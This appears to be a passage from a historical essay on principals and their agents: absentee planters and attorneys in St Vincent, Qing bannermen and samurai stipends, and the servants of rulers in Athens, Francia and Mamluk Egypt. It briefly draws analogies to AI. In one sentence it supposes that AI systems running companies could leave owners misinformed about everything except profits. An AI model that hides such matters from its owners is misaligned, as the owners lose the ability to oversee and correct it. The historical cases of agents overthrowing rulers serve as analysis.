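St Vincent and the Grenadines, usually Britain's second-largest Caribbean sugar producer at the time, kept the records that Jamaica lacked. Every estate had to declare its crops and the number of people it held in slavery, so that the government could set a local tax. A separate register of enslaved people, introduced to enforce the ban on the transatlantic slave trade, recorded who made each return and in what capacity. Smith and Forster combined the two sets of records. Their data cover 108 sugar estates from 1814 to 1829, except 1825 and 1826, and contain 1,454 observations, each for one estate in one year.

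Agents ran 59 percent of all estates in 1817 and 74 percent in 1829. The number of agent-run estates hardly changed. Smith and Forster attribute the increase in share mainly to the closure of small estates that owners had run themselves, many of which grew cotton in the Grenadines.

On average, an agent-run sugar estate made 193 hogsheads of sugar a year (a hogshead was a barrel holding 1,500 pounds), and an owner-run estate made 144. This doesn't show that agents were better managers. Successful planters tended to retire to Britain, so agents took over estates that were already large and productive. Smith and Forster therefore compare each estate with itself, using the equation

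yᵢₜ = γAᵢₜ + vᵢ + θₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here y is the output of estate *i* in year *t*, and A is 1 if an agent ran it that year and 0 if the owner did. The term v covers everything about the estate that stays the same, such as its soil and altitude, θ covers whatever affected all the estates in a given year, and ε is chance. The term γ is the difference an agent makes. Suppose an estate makes 100 hogsheads under its owner and 90 under an agent. If a drought reduced the output of the other estates by 10 hogsheads each over the same period, γ is zero. The estimate depends mainly on the 46 estates that switched between owner and agent at least once, since 49 always had an agent and 13 never did.

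An owner's decision to leave could still distort the result. Rabacca, for example, grew steadily under its owner before an agent took over in 1818, and its later output may have owed something to that good start. Smith and Forster therefore look at eight estates where the owner died without a natural successor to manage the estate, and so had not chosen when to hand over. European troops in the region died at a rate of 68 to 113 per 1,000 a year, mostly from fevers, and an estate's recent output did not predict such a death.

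This test uses the 42 estates that an owner was running when the records begin. A death without a successor raised the chance of having an agent by 66 percentage points. The increase was less than 100 points because some of the other estates also switched to agents. Output after such a death was about 5.5 hogsheads higher, after allowing for disruption in the year of the death and the next. Dividing 5.5 by 0.66 gives an estimate that having an agent raised output by about 8 hogsheads.

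The table gives the estimated effect of having an agent, with 95 percent ranges worked out from the published test statistics. Average output was 178 hogsheads a year, and average revenue was £8,378.

| Comparison | Sugar, hogsheads a year | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Between estates, allowing for location and year | +45 (+10 to +79) | +£2,400 (+£700 to +£4,100) |
| Each estate with itself | −4 (−15 to +8) | +£29 (about −£800 to +£800) |
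| Using owners' deaths | +8 (−25 to +42) | +£622 (−£1,000 to +£2,300) |

The apparent advantage of agents disappears when each estate is compared with itself over time. There is no evidence that estates were more or less productive under agents. The comparison makes a disastrous loss of output unlikely on average, but it can't rule out a loss of 5 percent, or about nine hogsheads of sugar. The test based on deaths is much weaker because there were only eight, and Smith and Forster warn that the method is biased in small samples. The individual histories are more informative. Output hardly changed on three of the eight estates and rose on two. At Belvedere, it fell when John McCaul died in 1823, then recovered.

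An earlier working paper, Smith and Forster (2013), was more favourable to agents. It used models that estimate how far each estate fell short of the most it could have produced, and in several of them agent-run estates were more efficient. The later article's more cautious result is the better guide, because it shows how easily the effects of good land can be mistaken for those of good management.

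The data could hide a real difference between owners and agents. The register recorded who was in charge only every few years, so Smith and Forster had to fill in the other years from the names recorded before and after. They also count tenants, executors and guardians as agents. A tenant who kept the surplus would have had the same reasons to work hard as an owner, unlike an attorney on a salary. And since the crop figures were used to set a tax, an owner who would keep the saving had more reason to under-report than an agent did, which could make agents look better than they were.

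### Costs, profits and theft

Owners wanted more than high output. Smith and Forster had no figures for costs, so they could not calculate profits. Their "revenue" is the declared quantity of sugar, rum and molasses multiplied by London prices, which does not show how much money reached the owner. Both measures would be the same if an attorney bought supplies from a friend at double the price, or declared the whole crop to the tax officials and then kept the money from some of the rum. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against Ragatz's picture of neglected estates than against Schaw's picture of thieving managers.

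It also compares agents with resident owners, who could be poor managers themselves. It doesn't measure how closely each absentee supervised his agent. Attorneys may have done as well as owners because absentees supervised them through letters and accounts, or because they would have managed well anyway to protect their reputations. The absentees were not obviously experts. By the early nineteenth century the average owner was in his early fifties, and many had acquired their estates by inheritance or marriage.

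Agents adapted to changing markets. In 1822, Britain relaxed its restrictions on West Indian exports to the United States, and molasses became more profitable relative to rum. Rum production fell sharply and molasses production rose. Agents ran most of the estates that made this change. An agent who had waited for the owner's instructions by post would have lost part of the season.

### Inspecting an estate from Britain

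Average results can hide bad agents, and some owners believed strongly that they had one. Hugh Perry Keane, the absentee owner of Liberty Lodge on St Vincent, complained of "the villainous mismanagement of my Estate" and sailed there twice to correct it. James Adam Gordon sent a special attorney to inspect his Fairhall estate in 1824, and the attorney's reports sharply criticised its managers.

Both men got information independently of the agents they were checking. Keane went to see for himself, which took him away from home for months and required him to recognise bad management when he saw it. Gordon hired an inspector who had that knowledge, but then had to trust the inspector, much as the regulator in Gujarat had to trust the agency that retook its auditors' readings. Smith and Forster give little weight to either case as evidence about agents in general, because critics of absentee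 ownership had picked out such stories and resident planters also ran estates badly.

### Why sugar was easy to count

In ordinary years an owner didn't need to send an inspector, because he could learn a good deal from the size of the sugar crop. Sugar, rum and molasses made up about 97 percent of the colony's exports in 1804 and 98.5 percent in 1824. An owner didn't need to know how to boil cane juice to see that his estate had made 150 hogsheads instead of 200. If the sugar was sold in Britain, he also had the buyer's receipt, which the attorney had not written. Rum was harder to track, since half of the colony's rum exports went to North America.

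A fall in output might mean a lazy manager or a dry year, and an owner could compare his crop with his neighbours' to help tell which. In 1825 a printer in Kingstown, St Vincent, published the crops of every estate in the colony back to 1801, listed by owner. An absentee with a copy could have made roughly the comparison that Smith and Forster made two centuries later. If his crop fell by a quarter and his neighbours' crops did not, he had good reason to ask questions. Each estate declared its own figures, but a manager who wanted to blame the weather would have needed his neighbours to report a bad year too.

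Owners also used standard accounts to follow the daily work. Harvard Magazine's *When Capital Trumps Labor* (2018) describes how the historian Caitlin Rosenthal found, in England, decades of annual reports that Caribbean managers had sent to absentee owners. In the American South, Thomas Affleck published a blank account book for cotton plantations between 1848 and 1860. Owners who used identical forms could compare plantations and years. Rosenthal chose the largest, most productive or best-documented estates, so her cases show what careful owners could do rather than what most owners did.

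She also argues that slavery made such records possible. Enslaved workers could not resign, so a planter could track one person's output for years and use the figures to demand more. *Compte rendu de C. Rosenthal, 'Accounting for Slavery'*, a review of her book, adds that recording lives as numbers let absentee owners act from a distance and dulled the managers' moral sense. On Nevis, if a manager's bad judgement caused an enslaved worker's death, the owner could deduct the price of a replacement from the manager's salary.

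Olaudah Equiano, the black abolitionist, believed that many absentees were humane men who had left their estates to "human butchers". If he was right, those owners learned little about this cruelty from their accounts. An overseer who drove people harder might look successful in the crop figures, and the people who could have told the owner otherwise had almost no way to reach him. People who own AI-run companies could be misled in the same way if they can check the profits but hear about everything else only from the AI systems running the companies.

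## Hereditary warriors on state stipends in China and Japan

A planter owned his estate, and the courts would defend his title whoever managed it. Most of the warriors who ruled China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) and Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1867) had no such property. They lived on stipends of silver or rice that passed from father to son. This income seemed safe because their own class ran the government that paid it. But it shrank in China, and in Japan men who were themselves samurai abolished it in 1876.

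### The Eight Banners

The Qing rulers were Manchus, from the northeast of what is now China. *Manchus and Han*, a history of their relations with the country's Han majority, describes how they organised their army. In 1615 their leader Nurhaci divided the tribes he had united into eight groups called banners, each with its own flag. His son added eight Mongol banners and eight for Han who had joined or surrendered to him, though the system kept the name Eight Banners. A soldier's wife and children belonged to his banner too, and membership was hereditary. By the nineteenth century there were about 300,000 banner soldiers, half of them in and around Beijing and the rest in garrisons across the empire. With their relatives they may have numbered six million, a little over 1 percent of the population.

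An ordinary cavalryman received 36 taels (Chinese ounces) of silver a year and a supply of grain. This was at least twice what the dynasty paid soldiers in the Green Standard, its separate Han army. The state also helped pay for weddings and funerals, and a soldier's widow kept half his stipend. In return, the men had to fight when the court needed them. They could also become officials or farm, but the court barred them from all other work, including trade. A man in a provincial garrison needed permission to go more than about seven miles from it.

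The right to farm was of little use to most banner families in the cities. Many around Beijing had received land after the conquest but later sold it illegally to their Han tenants. In Manchuria, where land was plentiful, banner villages grew their own food and were better off than the garrisons.

The historian David Campbell Porter regards the banners as a "service elite", a multiethnic caste whose privileges depended on its military and administrative work for the court. He likens them to the samurai. On this view, a stipend was pay for a job, unlike a landlord's rent. But the number of families kept growing while the number of jobs hardly changed.

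### More men than posts

Each company of bannermen kept a register of its men, and the captain used it to find a replacement when a soldier died or retired. Historians disagree about how many men never got a post. In three Beijing companies in 1904, between 38 and 53 percent of adult men had no pay. Family records from the northeast suggest that the shortage of posts was far worse there. Of the 230 males born into the Guan family over eight generations, 24 became soldiers and 7 officials. In the eighth generation, early in the nineteenth century, 3 of the 87 males were soldiers.

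The difference between these estimates matters a great deal for how people lived. Suppose a share *p* of the men have posts, each with a stipend of S, and there are as many women as men. Each person's share of the silver is then

S × *p* / 2.

With a stipend of 36 taels, that comes to 9 taels a year if half the men hold posts and 1.8 if one in ten does. The calculation is rough, since the Beijing percentages count only adult men and the family records include boys, but it shows how a soldier's good wage could still leave his relatives poor.

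After the Taiping war of 1851–64 the court was short of money and cut stipends by 30 to 40 percent. The novelist Lao She, whose father was a guard in Beijing on three taels a month, remembered that his family bought everything on credit. When the stipend arrived they paid their debts, which left so little cash that they had to borrow again.

The emperors had been trying to help the bannermen for two centuries. They cancelled debts, bought back land that bannermen had mortgaged, created reserve posts and moved families from Beijing to empty land in Manchuria. They also expelled many Han bannermen from the provincial garrisons and gave their places to Manchus and Mongols. In 1865 an edict allowed bannermen to leave and earn their own living, but the government never carried it out, and there is no sign that many asked to go. A man who had never learned a trade probably saw little to gain by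 giving up even a small chance of a stipend.

### Practising for the wrong war

The Qing court worried from the start that it would lose its skills. In 1636 Nurhaci's son reminded his officials that the descendants of the Jin, an earlier dynasty of conquerors from the same region, had forgotten how to ride and shoot and then lost their empire. According to edX's *Manchu Identity*, a university course on the period, the Manchus believed that their native institutions and ancestral ways had helped them win China.

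The court therefore tried to preserve mounted archery and the Manchu language, and made jobs depend on them. *Manchus and Han* describes an oral examination in Manchu every five years. A soldier who failed had until the next one to improve, and risked dismissal if he failed again. Bannermen could not sit the civil service examinations until they had shown they could shoot a bow on foot and from horseback. In one Beijing division, boys began training at seven.

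The language declined anyway. The Jiaqing emperor (reigned 1796–1820) complained that officials in his own household copied Manchu documents letter by letter without understanding them. In Hulan, a district in the far northeast, only about 1 percent of Manchus could read the language by the end of the century, and at most one in five hundred could speak it. Officials there had come to write documents in Chinese, so people had little use for Manchu outside the tests. Riding and archery drills continued but became a formality. The emperors gave up their great hunting expeditions in 1821. With plenty of free time and few permitted occupations, many bannermen kept songbirds, collected pigeon whistles or sang opera.

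The military record partly supports the view that stipends had made the bannermen soft. The conquest of Xinjiang in the 1750s was the last campaign in which banner troops were the main force, and they did badly against the White Lotus rebels of 1796–1804. But some historians reject the picture of simple decline, and Elliott (1990), in *Bannerman and Townsman*, gives a counterexample from the First Opium War. On 21 July 1842, a British force attacked the city of Zhenjiang on the Yangzi and took it in half a day. But the British had met almost no organised resistance in China until then, and they praised the bannermen's courage and their "steady and well-directed fire". One British observer thought the city would have been almost impossible to capture if the defenders had known modern weapons and military science. Many bannermen killed their families and then themselves to avoid defeat.

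Garrisons also fought hard against the Taipings, religious rebels who set out to destroy the Manchus. *Manchus and Han* records that the Nanjing garrison held out for thirteen days in 1853, after which the rebels massacred perhaps 30,000 people. The Hangzhou garrison survived a two-month siege in 1860 and fell the following year. Heilongjiang, in the northeast, reportedly sent more than 67,000 men to the wars, of whom only 10 to 20 percent survived. Those losses are probably exaggerated, but the fighting suggests that these men had done more than live off the state.

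The skills the court made its soldiers practise did at least as much harm as their idleness. In 1820 the emperor told banner soldiers in Jilin to hunt with bows rather than muskets, and in 1842 armoured steamships came up the Yangzi. The court could test its soldiers and dismiss the worst, but it used these powers to enforce the methods of the 1640s. Although some units got rifles and cannon from the 1860s, most of the banner army kept practising with the bow until the end of the century. People who try to stay competent while machines do their work could make the same mistake by practising the tasks they used to do instead of learning to judge how machines do them now.

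### Han armies and the Manchu court

Since banner troops could not defeat the Taipings alone, the dynasty relied on new armies that Han officials raised in the provinces. One of these officials, Zeng Guofan, recaptured Nanjing in 1864. The court had become a principal that depended on armed agents to do a job it could not do itself.

Those agents gained a large share of provincial government. *Manchus and Han* finds that bannermen made up 57 percent of governors-general, the most senior provincial officials, over the whole dynasty, but less than 35 percent between 1851 and 1912. Their share of ordinary governorships fell from 48 to 22 percent.

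In the central government in Beijing, Manchus and Han continued to share the top posts about equally, and bannermen held most of the posts below. In a count of 2,277 posts in the fourteen main central agencies, the rules reserved 68 percent for bannermen and 18 percent for Han. The court also favoured bannermen in new institutions. Its rifle force in Beijing, founded in 1862, recruited only bannermen, and the navy office, founded in 1885, had one Han among the 31 secretaries it employed over its ten years.

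The dynasty survived for 48 years after Zeng's victory. It had needed its agents' armies, but it still made the appointments, so a Han general who wanted to govern a province had good reason to stay loyal. The general who gained most from the dynasty's fall was Yuan Shikai, who was Han and became president of the new republic in 1912. But he belonged to a later generation and had not started the revolution that brought him to power.

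The court's methods of keeping control also made it enemies. Revolutionary writers objected to both the reserved posts and the stipends. Chen Tianhua complained that Manchus neither farmed nor laboured and did nothing but "sit and feed off the Han people", though the court had forbidden bannermen most other work.

### How samurai became officials

Samurai lived on the land among farmers until the 1580s, when the warlord Hideyoshi ordered them into castle towns and gave them stipends, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Transformation of Japan after the Meiji Restoration* (2017). Yamada (2021) explains in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* that local lords, the daimyo, wanted this because so many farmers had become paid warriors during a long civil war that too few remained to grow rice and pay taxes. The daimyo moved the samurai to town, disarmed the farmers and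 taxed the villages directly.

Peace came to Japan early in the seventeenth century. The country then had between 250 and 300 domains, each with a lord, or daimyo, and his officials under the loose control of the shogun. The daimyo turned their armies into civil services, but samurai inherited their ranks, and there were far more of them than the work required. William Elliot Griffis, an American who taught in Japan, wrote in 1871 of the country's "lazy rice-eaters who do not work".

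Some of them did work. Yamada describes how lower samurai gradually came to make policy on many subjects. They could not hold the matching titles, and their proposals had to reach the daimyo through men of higher birth. To get a sugar monopoly approved, a lower samurai who knew how to run one might have had to explain it to a superior who did not know how.

These men got their chance because the domains were short of money. A daimyo had to pay his samurai from the rice tax, but if he raised it, farmers might move to the next domain. Many lords cut spending a little and borrowed the rest. A few let able lower samurai reform the economy. Satsuma, in the far south, exported sugar, and Chōshū, in the west, became a centre of trade and finance. After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, some reforming domains began to modernise their armies and promoted men who had studied Western books.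 Reform failed in Mito, an early model for others, where upper samurai felt threatened and forced the daimyo to give up his position.

In the successful domains, each daimyo depended on agents who understood his affairs better than he did, and these agents took power. Opponents of the shogun gained control of Chōshū in a coup and of Satsuma through alliances within its government. In January 1868 they used the two domains' armies to seize the central government in the name of the emperor, whose family had been politically powerless for centuries. In 1871 they abolished the domains, including Chōshū and Satsuma.

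Shimazu Hisamitsu, the ruler of Satsuma, saw this as a betrayal by his servants. The other daimyo accepted it quietly. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, so many lords were glad to give up their domains, and the new government let them keep their private fortunes and gave them pensions and noble titles. The Qing court had kept the offices that its Han generals might have wanted, but a daimyo's title gave him much less protection once his subordinates controlled both the administration and the army.

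### The end of the stipends

About 400,000 samurai households, nearly 5 percent of the population, now depended on the central treasury. Yamada puts their stipends at more than 30 percent of state spending, and Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond* (2020), at between a quarter and a third. Samurai Archives, an online reference work, cites the historian Andrew Gordon for a figure of up to half of state revenue around 1873. The last figure differs partly because it is a share of revenue instead of spending.

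The government first tried to buy out the samurai. The National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend* describes an offer of December 1873 to anyone with a stipend below 100 koku, or 18,000 litres of rice. Those who gave up their stipends would get a lump sum, half in cash and half in government certificates. The next year the government extended the offer to all samurai. About a third of those eligible accepted, according to Basco and Tang.

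In 1876 the exchange became compulsory, and the government paid only in bonds, worth 173.9 million yen in total. *Samurai disestablished* gives the terms. Samurai with stipends of 1,000 yen or more a year received bonds worth between 5 and 7.5 years of income, at 5 percent interest. Those with less received up to 14 years of income, at up to 7 percent. The share of the old income that a family kept as interest was therefore

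years of income in bonds × interest rate.

The annual interest came to a quarter of the old stipend for the richest samurai (5 × 0.05) and 98 percent for the poorest (14 × 0.07). Yamada finds that most households could not live on this interest. Small stipends had already provided a poor living, and high inflation soon reduced what the fixed payments could buy. Other families lost their bonds in speculation because they did not understand how markets worked. The state's yearly payments to the samurai fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million.

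Most of the leaders who ended the samurai stipends were themselves lower samurai, from Satsuma and Chōshū. As ministers, they wanted money for industry and a modern army, and they no longer needed a stipend to live on or a daimyo's favour to rise. A class that expects its own members to protect its income is relying on their interests staying the same. People who live on a public income paid for by AI would likewise depend on whoever controlled the budget, even if those officials had grown up on the same payments.

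### Why most samurai did not rebel

Four major revolts broke out within a year. The largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, under Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution and then left the government. The government defeated the rebels, who included more than 30,000 former samurai. Even if each came from a different household, they represented less than 8 percent of samurai households.

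Samurai had by then lost their military leverage, because the government had created a conscript army in 1873 and no longer needed them to fight. Loyalty to their old domains also divided the rebels, who never co-ordinated their revolts. But Yamada gives most weight to what he calls "elite redeployment". The new state took in about 30 percent of former samurai, and at first they held nearly 80 percent of public posts. Others opened schools, many of which later became part of the state system. The government also lent money to those who wanted to start a business. More than half of samurai households eventually found an income from the state or from commerce, including many of the people most capable of leading a revolt.

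This explanation is plausible, though we can't tell from one country how many would have rebelled without the jobs. The business loans had modest results. Of 342 state-supported projects, 46 percent made money, 19 percent lost money and the rest had mixed results. Upper samurai generally did better than lower samurai because they had more capital and management experience. Evidently the lower samurai, who had produced the reformers, weren't the only ones with skill, and most of them had never been reformers.

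Many samurai also became part owners of banks. The government let banks use the bonds as capital, and the number of national banks rose from 6 in 1876 to 153 in 1879. Basco and Tang report that samurai and nobles provided 76 percent of the capital. Services grew and farming shrank where bonds were plentiful and a railway had arrived, but the bonds did little for overall long-run growth. According to some earlier studies, the samurai invested and managed badly. Their experience in government may not have taught them how to judge a bank.

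### Work, schooling and control of the payments

Samurai mostly worked as administrators and bannermen as soldiers, but this explains only part of the difference in how they fared. Bannermen held most of the central offices in China, but there were too few offices for six million people. Japan had more than 250 small governments to staff, and even there many samurai had nothing useful to do. Having many domains also helped because Satsuma could try something that Mito had rejected, whereas a banner garrison had no comparable freedom.

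The demands of the posts also mattered. *Manchus and Han* describes special translation examinations that were easier than the ordinary ones and closed to Han. About one bannerman in five or six passed at the highest level. An even simpler test led to work as a Manchu-language scribe. The finance ministry had 141 such scribes, almost half its official staff, who mainly translated Chinese documents into Manchu, which fewer and fewer people could read. Among governors-general, 72 percent of Han held one of the two higher degrees, compared with 34 percent of Manchu bannermen.

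In Japan before 1868, birth usually decided who held a title, and an able clerk could remain a clerk for life, so schooling was linked to office no more closely than in China. But lower samurai had the advantage of working on real problems, such as a domain's debts, and could see whether their solutions worked. Bannermen who translated documents that nobody needed had passed an examination and held an office, but they got little practice in governing.

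The skills of the bannermen and samurai did not determine whether their stipends survived. The Qing court cut payments to bannermen but did not end them, probably because it could not abandon the one group whose position depended entirely on the dynasty. Japan's new leaders had support outside the samurai class, including the conscript army, and in 1877 they cut the land tax, partly to stop landowners from backing the rebels. Many samurai families used their skills to find another living after the stipends ended, but those skills gave them no say in the decision, and Japan had no national parliament until 1890.

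## Rulers and the servants they relied on in Athens, Francia and Egypt

The lower samurai who ran Satsuma for their lord later abolished his domain. Many rulers have tried to avoid that fate by giving important work to people with no family or following in the country. Classical Athens and medieval Egypt both bought slaves for this purpose. The Athenians never lost control of theirs, but in 1250 the slave soldiers of Egypt killed their sultan and took over the state. The Frankish kings relied instead on noblemen, who took over the government and then the crown.

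### Public slaves in Athens

Athens was a democracy, with short breaks, from 508 to 322 BC. Citizens filled most offices by lot and for a single year, so a man might leave office just as he began to understand the public accounts. In *Democracy's Slaves*, the historian Paulin Ismard argues that this worked only because slaves owned by the city, the *dēmosioi*, supplied the experience. Hunt (2016), in *Paulin Ismard*, a review of the book, reports an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 public slaves for 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens. The slaves served as accountants, secretaries to the Council and assistants to the officials who ran the prison. Some, the "Scythian archers", were a kind of police.

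Ismard doubts that ordinary citizens could have done all of these jobs. Few could have found a particular decree in the city's archive, for example. In *L'esclave-expert et le citoyen*, Demont (2015) summarises Ismard as arguing that Athens honoured its expert slaves but kept every decision from them.

Athens is a test of whether amateurs can direct people who know more than they do. It doesn't show what idleness does to people, because most citizens farmed, traded or practised a craft as well as taking their turn in office.

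### The law on testing coins

An Athenian law of 375/4 BC, found in 1970 on a marble slab in the city's market square, concerns a public slave who tested silver coins. Stroud (1974) published it with a commentary in *An Athenian Law on Silver Coinage*. Giovannini (1975), in *Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C.*, takes the law as evidence of an emergency in which Athenians had stopped trusting their own coins and sometimes refused them.

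*Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*, translated in full at Attic Inscriptions Online, required the coin tester to sit in the market every day, except when the city was receiving payments and he worked in the Council chamber. If a coin had a core of bronze or lead, he had to cut it through at once and deposit it with the Council. Sellers had to accept any coin he approved. A tester who stayed away, or did not test as the law required, received fifty lashes.

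The law also set rules for the sellers and officials around him. A seller who refused an approved coin lost whatever he had on sale that day, and the person who denounced the seller received half if the case succeeded. Officials could decide cases worth up to ten drachmas but had to send larger ones to a jury. If an official ignored the law, any qualified citizen could report him to the Council, which could remove him and fine him up to 500 drachmas.

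Only the tester needed to know how to recognise a bad coin. The officials above him could see whether he was in his seat, and cutting the coins he rejected gave them evidence about his judgement too. If the two halves were solid silver, the merchant who had lost the coin could see that the tester had wronged him. It was harder to catch the tester passing a false coin, because sellers had to accept it and nobody had a reason to cut it open. The law created a second tester, at the port of Piraeus, for the convenience of merchants and shipowners. A false coin that one tester had passed might reach the other, although the law does not mention this as a purpose.

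The reward for denouncing a seller dealt with the free-riding that Olken suspected in Indonesian villages. The Athenians also put up a copy of the law beside each tester, so that traders who could read could check whether he was following it. But Athens also relied on the threat of whipping to control the tester, who was paid but could not resign.

### Rotation and audits

When citizen officials left office, they had to submit accounts to auditors also chosen by lot, and any citizen could bring a complaint. The orator Aeschines says an official could not leave the country until he had passed the audit. Slaves who stayed from year to year kept many of the records, so the auditors probably did not have to rely on the outgoing official's version alone.

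Rotation made it easy to get rid of a bad official, but it also removed good ones as soon as they had learned the job, which made the citizens more dependent on the slaves. Its great benefit was that it gave citizens practice in government. The Council had 500 members, who served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Over thirty years it had 15,000 places to fill, which required at least 7,500 different men. So a large share of the citizens who watched officials at work had once done similar work.

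The slaves' knowledge brought them little power. Peter Green, in the London Review of Books' *Democracy’s Slaves*, notes that even free physicians and scribes belonged to the politically powerless mass of early Athens. Slavery alone does not explain this lack of power, because Ismard also discusses slaves who became powerful as administrators for Greek tyrants. Hunt also reports that, unlike the royal slaves of other societies, the public slaves (*dēmosioi*) did not normally fight in wars and never developed a common identity. They worked in small groups under different boards of officials, while citizens made up the army and rowed in the fleet.

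Hunt has reservations about Ismard's account. Most of the evidence comes from Athens, and the rest is scattered over many centuries and kinds of government. Ismard may also understate how much expertise counted in politics. The historian Thucydides shows Pericles, the city's leading statesman, arguing from detailed figures about its money and manpower. Pericles was a general, and the Athenians elected their generals and let them serve year after year, evidently because they trusted selection by lot less when a mistake could lose a war.

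### The Frankish kings and their mayors

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the late fifth century. Its chief official, the mayor of the palace, at first managed only the royal household. But he influenced who saw the king and who received royal land, so noblemen wanted his favour. After King Dagobert I died in 639, several kings came to the throne as children, and a mayor or a queen mother governed for them.

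One mayor, Grimoald, seems to have tried to put his family on the throne too early. In the 650s a boy who was probably his son became king of the eastern Franks, and Grimoald was put to death by his enemies. His relatives waited longer to take the crown. His nephew Pippin II won a decisive battle in 687 and dominated the whole kingdom. When the king died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel left the throne empty and governed without a king for the rest of his life. Charles's sons faced revolts, so in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king. In 751 one of these sons, Pippin the Short, took the crown and sent Childeric to a monastery.

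The famous description of the last Merovingians comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne. Writing at least sixty years after Childeric's removal, Einhard describes a king with long hair, a flowing beard and one poor estate, who travels in an ox-cart and gives ambassadors the answers that others have taught him. Einhard's patrons owed their throne to Childeric's removal, so he had a good reason to make the old dynasty look useless. Later writers called the whole line after Dagobert the *rois fainéants*, or do-nothing kings.

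Modern historians accept that the last kings had little land and few followers, and that Childeric III was a figurehead, though the ox-cart may have been an old custom rather than a sign of poverty. But they generally reject the idea that the dynasty had been idle for a century. In 675 a group of nobles murdered Childeric II, who had ordered a beating for one of them, and they would hardly have needed to kill a king who did nothing. In about 710 the court of Childebert III ruled against one of the mayors, a son of Pippin II, in a dispute with the abbey of Saint-Denis over market tolls. Many historians therefore date the real collapse to the years after Childebert's death in 711, when Charles Martel won a civil war.

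On this evidence, the kings were weakened less by ignorance of government than by their dependence on armed noblemen. A king could appoint another mayor only if enough of these men would support the change. Land was the best reward he could offer them, but once he had given away an estate, he could not use it to win another supporter. The mayors' family had large estates of its own. By the time a child king grew up, the men around him owed their positions to somebody else. The royal title still protected the dynasty, since the mayors' family did not try again for the crown until about a century after Grimoald's death.

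### Egypt, 1249–1250

From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers bought boys from outside the Islamic world, brought them up as Muslims and trained them as cavalry. Such a soldier was called a *mamluk*, meaning "owned", though his master normally freed him after training. Al-Salih Ayyub, a sultan of Egypt who distrusted his own relatives, bought perhaps a thousand. He kept them in barracks on an island in the Nile, and they became known as the Bahriyya, from the Arabic word for the river.

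In June 1249 Louis IX of France led a crusading army that took the Egyptian port of Damietta. The sultan was very ill. His men carried him up the Nile to a camp at Mansura, where he died in November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, who had once been a slave, hid his death with the help of the army's commander and a senior eunuch. Servants kept taking meals to his tent, and orders went out with a forged signature. The three sent for the sultan's son Turanshah, who was governing a town in what is now south-eastern Turkey.

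French knights broke into Mansura in February 1250. The Egyptian commander died in the attack, but the Bahriyya trapped the knights in the streets and destroyed them. Turanshah arrived about two weeks later. His ships cut the French off from their supplies at Damietta, and when the hungry army retreated in April, the Egyptians captured most of it, including the king.

Turanshah then tried to take control of his father's servants. He gave high offices to men he had brought with him, demanded his father's treasure from Shajar al-Durr and threatened the leaders of the Bahriyya. In one story, he got drunk, cut the tops off candles with his sword and said he would do the same to the leaders. On 2 May a group of Bahri officers attacked him after a meal. He fled to a wooden tower and then to the river, where they killed him.

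The officers made Shajar al-Durr ruler, with the mamluk Aybak as commander of the army, rather than immediately claiming the throne themselves. Aybak soon replaced her, and the officers then installed a child from the old dynasty as sultan alongside him to satisfy the dynasty's supporters.

Turanshah was neither idle nor badly informed. He had governed a territory and had just helped to win a war, and he was right to think that the Bahriyya were too powerful for his safety. His mistake was to threaten them before he had the means to carry out the threat. Suppose a commander counts keeping his life and position as 1 and losing them as 0. If he waits, the sultan ruins him with probability *t*. If he joins a revolt, it succeeds with probability *p*. Revolt is the better choice when

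*p* > 1 − *t*.

He needs a better than 90 percent chance of success when *t* is 0.1, but only a better than 30 percent chance when *t* is 0.7. Threats, like an owner's audits, work only on agents who expect good service to protect them, and the Bahriyya no longer expected this. Their chance of success, *p*, was also high because they had trained together, lived in the same barracks and were already in camp with their weapons.

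### Keeping sons out of the corps

The mamluks went on importing boys to succeed them, and in principle their own sons could not join the corps. The sons were freeborn Muslims, and Islamic law forbade enslaving them. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, gives other reasons for the rule. Recruits became loyal to one another through shared training far from home, and a son raised in a rich house in Cairo lacked those ties. Officers lived on revenue from land that the state granted them in return for service and could take back. If sons had inherited this land, the state would have lost the means to pay new soldiers.

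The rule addressed the problem of idle heirs by making each generation of officers earn its position, so none could retire on a hereditary income like that of the Manchu bannermen. Some officers' sons still obtained commands, but the rule was weakest for the sultans themselves. Descendants of the sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the century after his death in 1290, though powerful commanders controlled most of them after 1341. In the fifteenth century a sultan would often name his son as heir, and the army would usually remove the son within a year or so and install another former slave.

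Officers also found ways to leave their sons money. Some turned land into religious endowments, which the state could not easily seize and which could pay the founder's family an income. Blaydes compares surveys of Egyptian farmland from the late fourteenth and late fifteenth centuries, which show that the share supporting soldiers fell and the share in endowments rose. She argues that this weakened the state's finances and left it vulnerable to the Ottomans, who conquered it in 1517. She partly blames the rule against inheritance, because an officer whose son could not succeed him had less reason to care what happened to the regime after his death. Floods, plague and changes in trade also hurt Egypt in these years, so the endowments were at most one cause among several.

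The rule produced capable rulers but not secure ones. Qutuz, a mamluk who became sultan, defeated the Mongols in 1260, but some of his own officers murdered him on the way home. Of the first thirteen sultans, only Baybars and Qalawun established themselves firmly and avoided both overthrow and murder. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, describes a sultan as being "as often the captive of his amirs and mamluks as their master" (amirs were senior officers). Most of these sultans had done the same job as the men who threatened them, so they probably understood their agents as well as almost any ruler has.

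The state itself lasted 267 years, about as long as the Merovingian dynasty. Beaumont (2004) points out that older historians deplored its violence and then had trouble explaining how it survived so long. The officers fought over who should be sultan, but they all had an interest in preserving the system that paid them.

### How long rulers lasted

Egypt was an extreme case of a wider difference between the Islamic world and Western Europe. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long rulers stayed in power in the two regions. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century. Starting sometime in the tenth century, European reigns became longer, partly because fewer kings lost their thrones to rivals.

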